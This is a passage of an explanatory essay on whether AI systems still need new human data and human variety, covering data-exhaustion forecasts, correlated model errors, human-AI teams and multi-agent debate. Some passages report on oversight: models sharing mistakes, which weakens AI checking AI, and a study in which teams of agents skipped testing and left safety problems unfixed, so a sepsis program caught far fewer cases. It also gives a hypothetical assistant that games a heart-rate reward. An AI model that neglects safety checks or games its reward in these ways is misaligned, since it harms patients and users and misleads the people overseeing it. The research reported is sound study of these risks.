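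An archive can also make something common look rare. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of web content, though more than a billion people speak it. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Many smaller languages have almost no written record, and only their remaining speakers can supply one. For a rare disease, a blood test can reveal an abnormal protein that no doctor has ever described, but only the patient can report a metallic taste.

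### When does the text run out?

When forecasters predict that AI will "run out" of data, they mean that developers will have no unused public text left to add to their training sets. Developers will still be able to train new models on the text they have already used.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla et al., 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) gave a later date, predicting that they would exhaust public human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

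The later forecast starts from an estimate that Google's index held 250 billion pages with about 1,750 tokens of text each, or about 440 trillion tokens in total. A fuller simulation gave a median of 510 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues judged 10 to 40% of this good enough to use, then adjusted upward because models can benefit from training on the same text several times. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would match the effective stock in just under four years. A web twice as large would have delayed that date by less than ten months, so the forecast depended much more on whether developers would keep expanding their datasets so quickly.

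More recent estimates are more pessimistic. Epoch AI, where Villalobos and colleagues did this work, wrote in 2025 that developers could plausibly run out of general-purpose public text before 2027, although it expected synthetic data, images and video to make up for the shortage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the public internet holds only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and says training sets are already approaching that size. Its figure is far below 300 trillion probably mostly because it counts less text as usable. By this stricter standard, the shortage has more or less begun, but it did not prevent the mathematical proofs of October and November 2026.

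People also continue to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. By their figures, about five-sixths of the text on the internet is outside the pages that search engines index.

### How much of the web is AI text?

It is becoming harder to tell which new pages on the public web were written by people. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 through an AI detector, which found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. Many pages in the sample were older than ChatGPT, and the share was 35% among those dated after its release in November 2022.

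However, only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random selection. The sample also contains too few pages from behind paywalls and logins. The detector flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write them. Pew Research Center checked its results with a second detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. But because most pages show no signs of AI, two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on about 90%.

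Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled the same web archive and reached much higher figures for August 2026. They estimate that 24% of all pages, and 33% of English-only pages, contained text that AI had written or edited. They corrected for false alarms and missed AI text, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The correction alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Pew's detector would have had to miss about 70% of the AI pages. The share of English pages with AI text is therefore uncertain by a factor of three, but both studies find a steep rise. Visokay and colleagues put the rise at 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before.

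The AI text is more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues find it on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, but on 11.6% of pages from the most-linked sites and about 6% of pages with .gov and .edu addresses. A developer can therefore still find mostly human writing by sticking to well-known institutions. But that would exclude small sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder's site in the study's sample, where people may record things that nobody else has noticed.

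Text worded by an AI can still report something a person observed. If a rabbit breeder discovers that a new feed makes the animals ill and has a chatbot tidy up the report, a detector may flag the page as AI-written, even though the observation is new and came from a person.

### Where programmers' questions went

People have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. The yearly total fell from 1.34 million in 2022 to 789,000 in 2023 and 109,000 in 2025.

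In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg warns against blaming AI for the whole decline, which began long before ChatGPT. Moderators also went on strike in 2023, and users had complained for years about hostile treatment. But the site still received more than a million questions a year despite those complaints, so AI probably explains much of the later collapse.

The site's 24 million questions and 36 million answers are still there, but they increasingly describe old tools. An AI system can partly make up for this by reading a new tool's documentation and running code to see what breaks, but that would not show which parts of the tool confuse people. Programmers now tend to ask a chatbot about those parts, so the company that runs it can see their questions but other programmers can't.

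### What developers pay for

According to Transformer, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on computing. Some of the data spending goes on old books. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, an article on the Chinese news site TMTPost about a July 2026 investigation by 404 Media, describes AI companies buying second-hand books through a broker called ISBNdb, in orders of 1,000 to a million. The buyers show no preference for any subject or author. Workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy what is left. ISBNdb's selling point is that a book printed before 2022 cannot contain chatbot text.

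Anthropic had earlier spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in the same way. A US judge ruled in 2025 that this was lawful, but the company had also downloaded pirated books, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that claim. Offers for ordinary licences are far smaller, at about $10 a book for permanent training rights, according to an executive at the publisher Packt. One more old book is apparently worth little to a developer, although the price is also low because most authors have little bargaining power. PPC Land reports that Reddit, whose users keep adding new discussions, earned $36 million from licensing its data in a single quarter.

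Paying people to write in bulk would add little to a model's training data. A million people writing 1,000 words every working day would produce about 0.3 trillion tokens in a year, or 3% of a 10-trillion-token training set. Experts can contribute more by writing tasks. A lawyer might draft a contract with a hidden flaw, along with rules for grading answers, and a model could then practise on the task thousands of times.

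The supply of expert-built training tasks is hard to expand quickly. Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, including some that teach models to resist hidden instructions planted by attackers. Its chief executive, Peter McIntyre, told Transformer that this work requires top specialists in attacking AI systems, and that the number available to hire is limited. He warned that companies that hurry will "just produce slop". Demand for these specialists could disappear once models write better tasks than the specialists do.

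### Conversations with chatbots

Developers get other human input for free from people who use their chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Bestvater and colleagues note that 24% of American adults use chatbots daily. If a billion people each typed only 100 words a week, they would produce more than 6 trillion tokens a year.

Some of this material is more independent of AI than the rest. A user who writes that a suggested repair did not stop a leak reports a fact that does not depend on what the chatbot expected. A café owner who chooses among three names the chatbot proposed expresses a real preference but does not contribute a new name. Other users paste in text that an AI system wrote.

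A chatbot's advice also affects what its developer can learn from the conversations. If the chatbot always recommends the same exercise for back pain, the logs will contain many reports about that exercise and few about any other. The developer could reduce this problem by varying the advice, or by having the chatbot ask for people's ideas before offering its own. The developer would still be learning from people who use AI every day, and a later section considers whether such people keep thinking independently.

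### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that models have nearly exhausted what human data can teach them about mathematics, programming and science. They say a fixed method of making synthetic data would not help for long, because a stronger system soon outgrows it. They expect AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. As an agent improves, it can attempt harder tasks, so it keeps learning from experience. Silver and Sutton have since founded companies to pursue this idea.

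One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated another 100 million by practising with a proof checker, without needing a continuing supply of human work.

Silver and Sutton argue that if an expert rates a plan before anyone tries it, an AI agent cannot learn to prefer plans that are better than the expert realises. They therefore propose "grounded" rewards, which measure the results of the agent's actions. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Silver and Sutton point out that an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people needed experiments to move beyond such ideas.

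Grounded rewards still involve people. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake was tasty or that a headache hurt less as a grounded reward. They compare the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though that experience includes people. Other signals on their list, such as sales and likes, record human choices. In these cases the agent relies on people's reactions to the results of a plan instead of experts' opinions of the plan, and those reactions are also new human input.

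Experience can be slow to gather. AlphaProof could produce 100 million proofs because it worked entirely on computers. A thousand laboratories each running one experiment a day would need about 270 years to run as many. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials cannot finish overnight and that this may slow AI's improvement. Transformer cites self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop, partly because each round of learning must go slowly enough to be safe. A better learner would need fewer rounds. Teenagers, for example, learn to drive in about 20 hours. But Transformer suggests that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn whether a medicine slows ageing.

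Some goals have no reliable signal to learn from. An assistant rewarded for lowering users' resting heart rates might recommend beta blockers to healthy people, even though the drugs wouldn't make them fitter. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' satisfaction adjust how the reward combines the various signals. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning. This should work for fitness, because users notice whether climbing stairs has become easier. It would work less well for a school curriculum, whose effects may not show for decades.

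Silver's company is trying the most extreme version of the idea. It trains its systems without pretraining or any human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. If that approach succeeded in medicine or engineering, a superintelligence might not need even the archive of past human work.

### Stock or flow?

The need for a fixed stock of data ends once someone has collected enough. A compound's boiling point, for example, takes one good measurement, which a machine can make. Models learned to read, calculate and write code from a stock of human work, and the theorems on retained data suggest that a stock can also prevent collapse as long as the thing being modelled stays the same. The chipmakers' unwritten skills and the endangered languages are stocks too, but nobody has finished collecting them, and a language has to be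 recorded before its last speaker dies.

News, slang and preferences keep changing, so AI needs a continuing supply of new data about them. Much of that data has to come from people, but the amount can be small. A random sample of 1,000 people is usually enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share of a country prefers one policy to another. Learning about rare experiences takes far more people. If a new drug makes one patient in 10,000 lose their sense of taste, its maker would need reports from about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of hearing about at least one case.

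## Do people make different mistakes from AI systems?

People with no new facts can still help an AI system by catching its mistakes, but only if they tend to be right where it is wrong. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how accurate it is and how often it repeats the first one's mistakes.

### Why a hundred models can be worth fewer than two

Suppose several models estimate how many people will catch flu next winter, and a health service averages their answers. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of *N* estimates then has an error variance of

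σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.6, each model's error behaves like the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance 0.6, and a part of its own, with variance 0.4. Averaging cancels the separate parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. The variance of the average is 0.68 with five models and 0.604 with 100, and it never falls below 0.6. If the errors were independent, the variance would be 0.5 with two models, already lower than with 100 similar ones, and 0.01 with 100.

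### What one person adds

Now add a person whose estimates are much noisier, with a variance of 4, but whose errors are unrelated to the models' errors and average out to zero. Giving the person and the pool of 100 models equal weight would be a mistake, because it would raise the variance from 0.604 to 1.15. The best weighting trusts each source in inverse proportion to its variance, and it cuts the pool's variance by the fraction

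pool's variance ÷ (pool's variance + person's variance)

The person cuts the pool's variance by 0.604 ÷ 4.604, or 13%, a worthwhile gain from someone so much less accurate than the models. If the pool's variance were 0.01, the same person would cut it by only 0.25%.

The calculation assumes that the health service knows both variances and that the person's errors are independent of the pool's. If the two sets of errors instead have a correlation of 0.2, the cut falls from 13% to under 4%, and at 0.39 the service would do best to ignore the person. For the pool with a variance of 0.01, the person adds nothing at a correlation of just 0.05. If someone is far less accurate than the models, their errors therefore have to be almost entirely independent of the models' errors for them to help.

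A bias that all the models share makes the person more valuable. If every model overestimates by 1 on average, the pool's mean squared error rises by 1, and adding more models of the same kind won't remove that increase. The unbiased person now cuts the total error by 29%, or by 20% for the pool with a variance of 0.01. People with the same bias as the models would not help. The health service has to suspect a bias of roughly this size, or it will give the person too little weight, but it doesn't have to know whether the models guess too high or too low.

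### How similar are the models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. One test set had 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Random choice is a weak benchmark because almost all models and people are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others.

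To measure whether models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, researchers must correct for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so only agreement above 82% suggests a real similarity. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) applied a refined version of this correction to 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

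Results from 2026 suggest that the newest models also make similar mistakes. In *FinGREAT* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages from financial documents, and 27 of those passages were the same. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of only two or three passages, though some of the passages may be ambiguous. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, and found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one, so models can differ widely in the mistakes they make. For numerical estimates, where the averaging formula applies most directly, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of about 0.65 after reducing the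 influence of extreme values.

Such correlations make voting much less useful. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, though nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. By the same arithmetic as above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but that figure comes from simulated panels. Kohli also counted whatever most of 100 people had said as the right answer, which favours people.

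In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics. Every model missed the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted, though that was only 17 problems. Someone who thinks differently could contribute most on problems like these, because choosing among the models' answers cannot solve them.

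Shared errors also limit what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. A model can therefore become more accurate than the one it learns from, provided that each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong.

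None of these studies establishes why models are so alike. Plausible causes include overlapping training text, similar post-training and training on one another's output. Developers might also be able to make models differ on purpose.

### Do models also have the same ideas?

A request for a slogan or a metaphor has no right answer, so similarity between models is homogenization rather than shared error. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. To measure how similar the answers were, they converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to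 0.82. When asked for a description of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this scale. Jiang and colleagues gave 0.1 to 0.2 as a reference point, but that is the similarity between answers to unrelated requests. Comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief are different ideas, yet pairs like this typically score about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them score above 0.8. The models' answers score above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained, but much less than first appeared.

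Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of the metaphors for time in Jiang and colleagues' data mention a river. That is very repetitive, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people do so today. Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested both people and models on creative tasks and, as Kim and colleagues report, found that models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. The evidence therefore suggests that models' ideas are less varied than people's, though it is unclear by how much.

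### Teams of people and machines

Chess was the first well-known case of people adding something to a strong machine. In 1998, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs were skilled at deciding which positions to investigate and which program to believe. Chess programs then became so strong that this skill lost most of its value. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that human-computer teams now play worse than a computer alone, though it gives no data.

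Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in 106 experiments, mostly with older AI systems. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people alone where the people had been better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI had been better. The best possible weighting of two estimates is never worse than the better estimate, so those losses must come from how people used the AI's advice. Radiologists in one experiment, for example, gave the AI's opinion too little weight and treated it as independent of their own.

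In the medical diagnosis study by Zöller and colleagues (2025) described earlier, physicians and models worked separately and a formula combined their lists of likely diagnoses, so doctors had no chance to misuse the models' advice. The researchers attribute the mixed groups' success to physicians and models making different kinds of errors, since physicians often knew the answer when the models failed. The models were from the GPT-4 era, so the size of the benefit may have changed since.

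*Beyond AI advice* (2026) also argues for combining separate judgements. In one method, a person and an AI each give a verdict, and a second person decides if the two verdicts differ. Suppose each question has two possible answers, each person is right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the method is right 82.6% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the method is right only 86.8% of the time, so adding people makes the result worse than using the AI alone.

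*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people could still help a model by combining answers from more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Using the confidence of each to choose between their answers raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%.

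*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether a model was lying or whether a plan was safe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so people were a better source of second opinions than another model. The researchers chose tests that were difficult for models, and people would have less to add on easier ones.

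Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Claude Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time. None of the researchers' methods came close to this, and on average even the best of them did slightly worse than relying on the better source alone. Some of the people's corrections were probably lucky guesses, which no method could identify in advance. Seeing the model's suggestions also made people more like the model, and so less useful for checking it. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, but this fell to 20.6% after they had seen its three most likely answers.

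### Can diversity beat ability?

Invention is often more like searching for a better design than estimating a number. Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* that variety can matter more than skill in such a search. In their simulation, 2,000 points form a ring, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three step sizes, such as 1, 5 and 11. It moves forward by one of them if that leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. The next solver in the group then starts from that point, and the group continues until no solver can reach a higher value.

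Ten solvers chosen at random reached an average value of about 94.5, while the ten that did best alone reached about 92.6. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck at the same points.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem in which a large random group of solvers does better on average than a group of the best solvers. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a result worse, that none always finds the best point, that a single type of solver is the best on average, and that at every point except the best one, some solver can find an improvement. A large enough population contains many copies of the best type, so a group of the best solvers consists entirely of copies and gets stuck wherever one of them would. A large random group includes every type, so it always reaches the best point.

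The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She pointed out that it compares clones of a solver that sometimes cannot improve with a group that, by assumption, always can, so the assumptions nearly guarantee the conclusion and the theorem implies nothing about real committees. She also found an error in the theorem as stated, and argued that the random group in the simulation benefits from randomness, not diversity. Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the variety of the solvers does explain the result.

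Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) identified a more important limit in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. When every point has a random value, being good at one problem doesn't predict being good at the next, so there are no real experts. When the researchers gave neighbouring points more similar values, as similar bridge designs might have, the advantage of diverse groups could disappear.

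Thompson is right that the theorem cannot show that diverse groups are generally better. But the mechanism is real, and it gives a precise condition for when a person can help an AI system with a search. The system must get stuck at some point where the person can see a better move. The person must also be able to tell a better result from a worse one, but doesn't have to be the better searcher overall.

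### How independent are people of models that learned from them?

Models learned from human writing, so one would expect them to pick up misconceptions that many writers share, and much less of any one person's unusual beliefs. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models on questions about everyday situations. For example, if a pot of soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, the soup is more likely to get colder than warmer, but both people and models often got this wrong. The model that matched people best was a small one from Google, whose accuracy across types of question had a correlation of 0.89 with people's.

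DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people. These stronger models' answers were worse than weaker models' at predicting which questions people would find hard. If this pattern is general, models' mistakes become more like one another's and less like people's as the models improve. People's errors would then be more independent of the models' errors, but people would also be less accurate relative to the models, which would make that independence less useful.

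People and models differ most clearly in which kinds of task they get wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about images, while models did best on mathematics and worst on images. Counting objects in a picture was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. People could therefore still catch visual mistakes, at least until models' vision improves. Within a task, people's and models' mistakes may be more alike. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that both made similar kinds of error in similar proportions.

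Evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But it measures error as the forecast minus what happened, so if three perfect forecasters each gave a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors would match exactly. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from the unpredictability of events. The paper also found that, before ChatGPT, people had overestimated and underestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subject areas as the models. This suggests that the models inherited human biases, though the comparison covers only five subject areas.

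Researchers may soon struggle to measure human independence at all. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online to compare with the models' answers, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the collected metaphors.

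## Could a variety of AI systems replace human variety?

Today's models make many of the same mistakes, but that may only reflect how similarly companies build them. A designer with full control over training could make two minds that differ more than any two people do, such as one that had read nothing written since 1850 and another that knew the sea only through sonar. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this possibility to argue that a superintelligence would not need people for their variety. Existing experiments test a more modest claim, that a group of language models performs better when its members differ. None of the experiments below includes a group of people for comparison.

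### Ways to make models differ

Developers can give models different training data, architectures, training goals or roles. They can also sample several answers at random or let each model learn from its own experience. But models can catch one another's mistakes only if they get different questions wrong, and two models can word their arguments differently and still reach the same wrong answer.

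The simplest way to seek variety from AI is to ask one model the same question several times. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tried this with 23 models that anyone can download. On a test of academic knowledge, a majority vote among nine answers raised average accuracy from 69.9% to 76.8%. Varying the amount of randomness from one answer to the next made no measurable difference. But voting can't remove a misconception that the model repeats in most of its answers.

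Assigning personalities to copies of a model mostly changes how they word their answers. Ferreira and colleagues gave copies personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, then had them discuss each question. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell by about 4 points when the personas were as different as possible and by 7 when they were nearly identical. More varied personas did not make the copies disagree more often in their first answers.

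Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared giving agents different personas with using different models. They measured how much a group's texts differed in meaning to estimate how many distinct lines of reasoning it produced. On school science questions, personas raised this estimate by 0.15 but the accuracy of the group's vote by only 0.2 points. Using three different models raised the estimate by 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points. Doing both raised accuracy by 6.1 points, so personas may help when the models also differ.

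Across seven tests, two agents that differed in both ways scored 67.7%, while 16 identical ones scored 65.3%. But the 65.3% is an average over three kinds of model, so the best of the three may have scored higher.

Retraining a model from a different random starting point adds little variety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in this way had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Models with different architectures can also share errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four families made the same errors about writing systems, and attributes this to their shared web text. If similar post-training also contributes, as Spiro suggests it does for forecasting errors, different training goals might help, but none of these experiments tested them.

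Adding weak models to a group of AI judges can easily make the group more independent without making it much more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that six leading judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and that adding five small judges raised this to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, because the small judges were right about two-thirds of the time on questions where guessing is right half the time. Three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% without the small judges.

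### Dividing the archive among several models

Training models on different data looks more promising. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, each copy wrote continuations of the passages in its own share. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the copies, and repeated the process for ten rounds. With one copy, the procedure closely resembles the closed loop in the *Nature* paper on model collapse, and both use beam search.

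Hodel and West scored each group by its members' average perplexity on real Wikipedia articles over all the rounds so far. By this measure, a single model did best for the first three rounds with OPT-125m and the first two with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model of about the same size. Over ten rounds, groups of four models did best in both cases. When the researchers extended the OPT-125m experiment to 20 rounds, the best group size kept rising.

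The single model does better at first because it trains on all 800,000 tokens, while each model in the group of 16 trains on only 50,000. The extra data helps most in the first round, when the text is real. In later rounds, the single model trains on its own output, and more of that text means more errors to absorb. Each model in a larger group trains on less of this flawed text, and most of it comes from models that started with other articles. A passage may be useful for training another model even if it is useless for training the one that wrote it. The group of 16 began with relatively high perplexity but improved over the rounds.

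Part of the benefit may therefore come from smaller training sets, not from variety. Hodel and West tested this by pairing OPT-125m with GPT-2 and giving both models the same data. Mixed pairs did better than pairs of identical models, which suggests that variety matters too. But the two models had already learned from different collections of human text, so some of the variety between them came from humans.

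The best number of models also depended on their size. With a version of OPT almost three times as large, it rose from four to 16 over ten rounds, because small groups of larger models collapsed faster. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with original articles in every round narrowed the differences between groups but hardly changed the best number.

All the data in this experiment began as human text, and the models had learned English from human writing. Nothing in the loop could add a fact that this material lacked. The experiment therefore tests how well a group of models preserves existing information, not whether the group could add to it. None of the models had more than 355 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading chatbot, so the best number of models could be quite different for today's systems.

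### What models gain and lose by learning from each other

*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) examines what models learn from one another's text, using two copies of a one-billion-parameter Meta model. Both copies trained on the same collection of books, but one also trained on science questions and the other on school mathematics problems. In each later generation, half of each copy's training data came from its original human datasets and half from text the two copies had written.

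After 15 generations, the science model's loss on mathematics had fallen from 2.0 to 1.4, though nobody had given it the mathematics dataset. When the copies did not exchange text, that loss rose to 2.5. The mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0, and both copies stayed about as good at their own subjects. Some of this gain may just be familiarity with the answer format. When the copies trained only on synthetic text after the start, they still learned from each other, but the mathematics model's loss on its own subject rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

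Vu and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, such an exchange can fully make up for missing data. Suppose several hospitals build models that predict blood pressure, and one hospital has no data on children. Its first predictions for children will be biased. If the other hospitals' synthetic records cover children, and every hospital keeps training on its own real records, the bias can shrink to zero over successive generations of models.

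The exchange also made the two language models more alike. The similarity in meaning between their answers rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science, from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics, and from 0.50 to 0.64 on passages from the shared books. Without the exchange, their answers became less similar on both specialities. Models therefore lose the differences they learn from. To keep learning from one another, they would need new differences, such as those that come from data only one of them receives.

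Separate experience could supply such data. If one copy of a model spent a year running a greenhouse and another spent the year repairing lifts, each would encounter problems the other had never seen. This is probably the closest AI equivalent of how people come to differ, but none of these experiments tested it.

### Do groups of AI agents correct each other?

A group benefits from its members making different mistakes only if it can work out which member is right. One common method is debate, in which several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own over a few rounds before voting. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, three copies of a model debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on the tests that left room for improvement. But a vote among nine separate answers did about as well as the debate on three tests and better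 on a fourth, and used less than a third as many tokens.

Discussion between copies of one model adds little new information. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave such copies the same evidence, had them judge whether it supported a statement, and found that discussion mostly adjusted their existing judgements.

In Ferreira and colleagues' study, teams of different models overturned a wrong first majority 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams of copies of one model. But a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models was right slightly more often than their debate, at 89.4% against 88.4%. Nearly all the benefit came from combining different answers, and discussion added nothing. However, these were small models answering questions with known answers, and discussion may help more in work such as designing an experiment.

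Mixing models can also lower performance. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams did worse than a team of only their better model in six of eight comparisons. On hard mathematics problems, a team of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 58.8%, but a team that was half Qwen and half Meta's Llama scored 33.7%. Yet on the same problems, a team combining Llama with Mistral's Ministral scored 62.0%, although neither model scored above 40% in a team of its own. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed teams performed between the best and worst teams of identical models.

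Training can make discussion between models more useful. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a team of two kinds of model trained for debate scored an average of 5 points higher after debating, and improved on all four tests.

Agents in a group can also fail to correct an error that each of them would have fixed alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage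 points lower than the single agent's did.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close this gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix problems they noticed outside their own task. These behaviours statistically explained 84% of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it.

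Because the agents were copies, this experiment can't show whether varied agents would do better. The gap also depended on the task, and was only 3 points when Mythos Preview built a program that recommends news articles. But the result suggests why a safety role helps and a Zen master role doesn't. The safety lead has a reason to run the whole program and see what it does to patients, so it gets evidence that the other agents don't have.

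Separate agents also have to coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four everyday situations, including a group food order, and found worse results in all of them when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Variety among agents brings a net benefit only if its gains outweigh this disadvantage.

### Planned and unplanned differences

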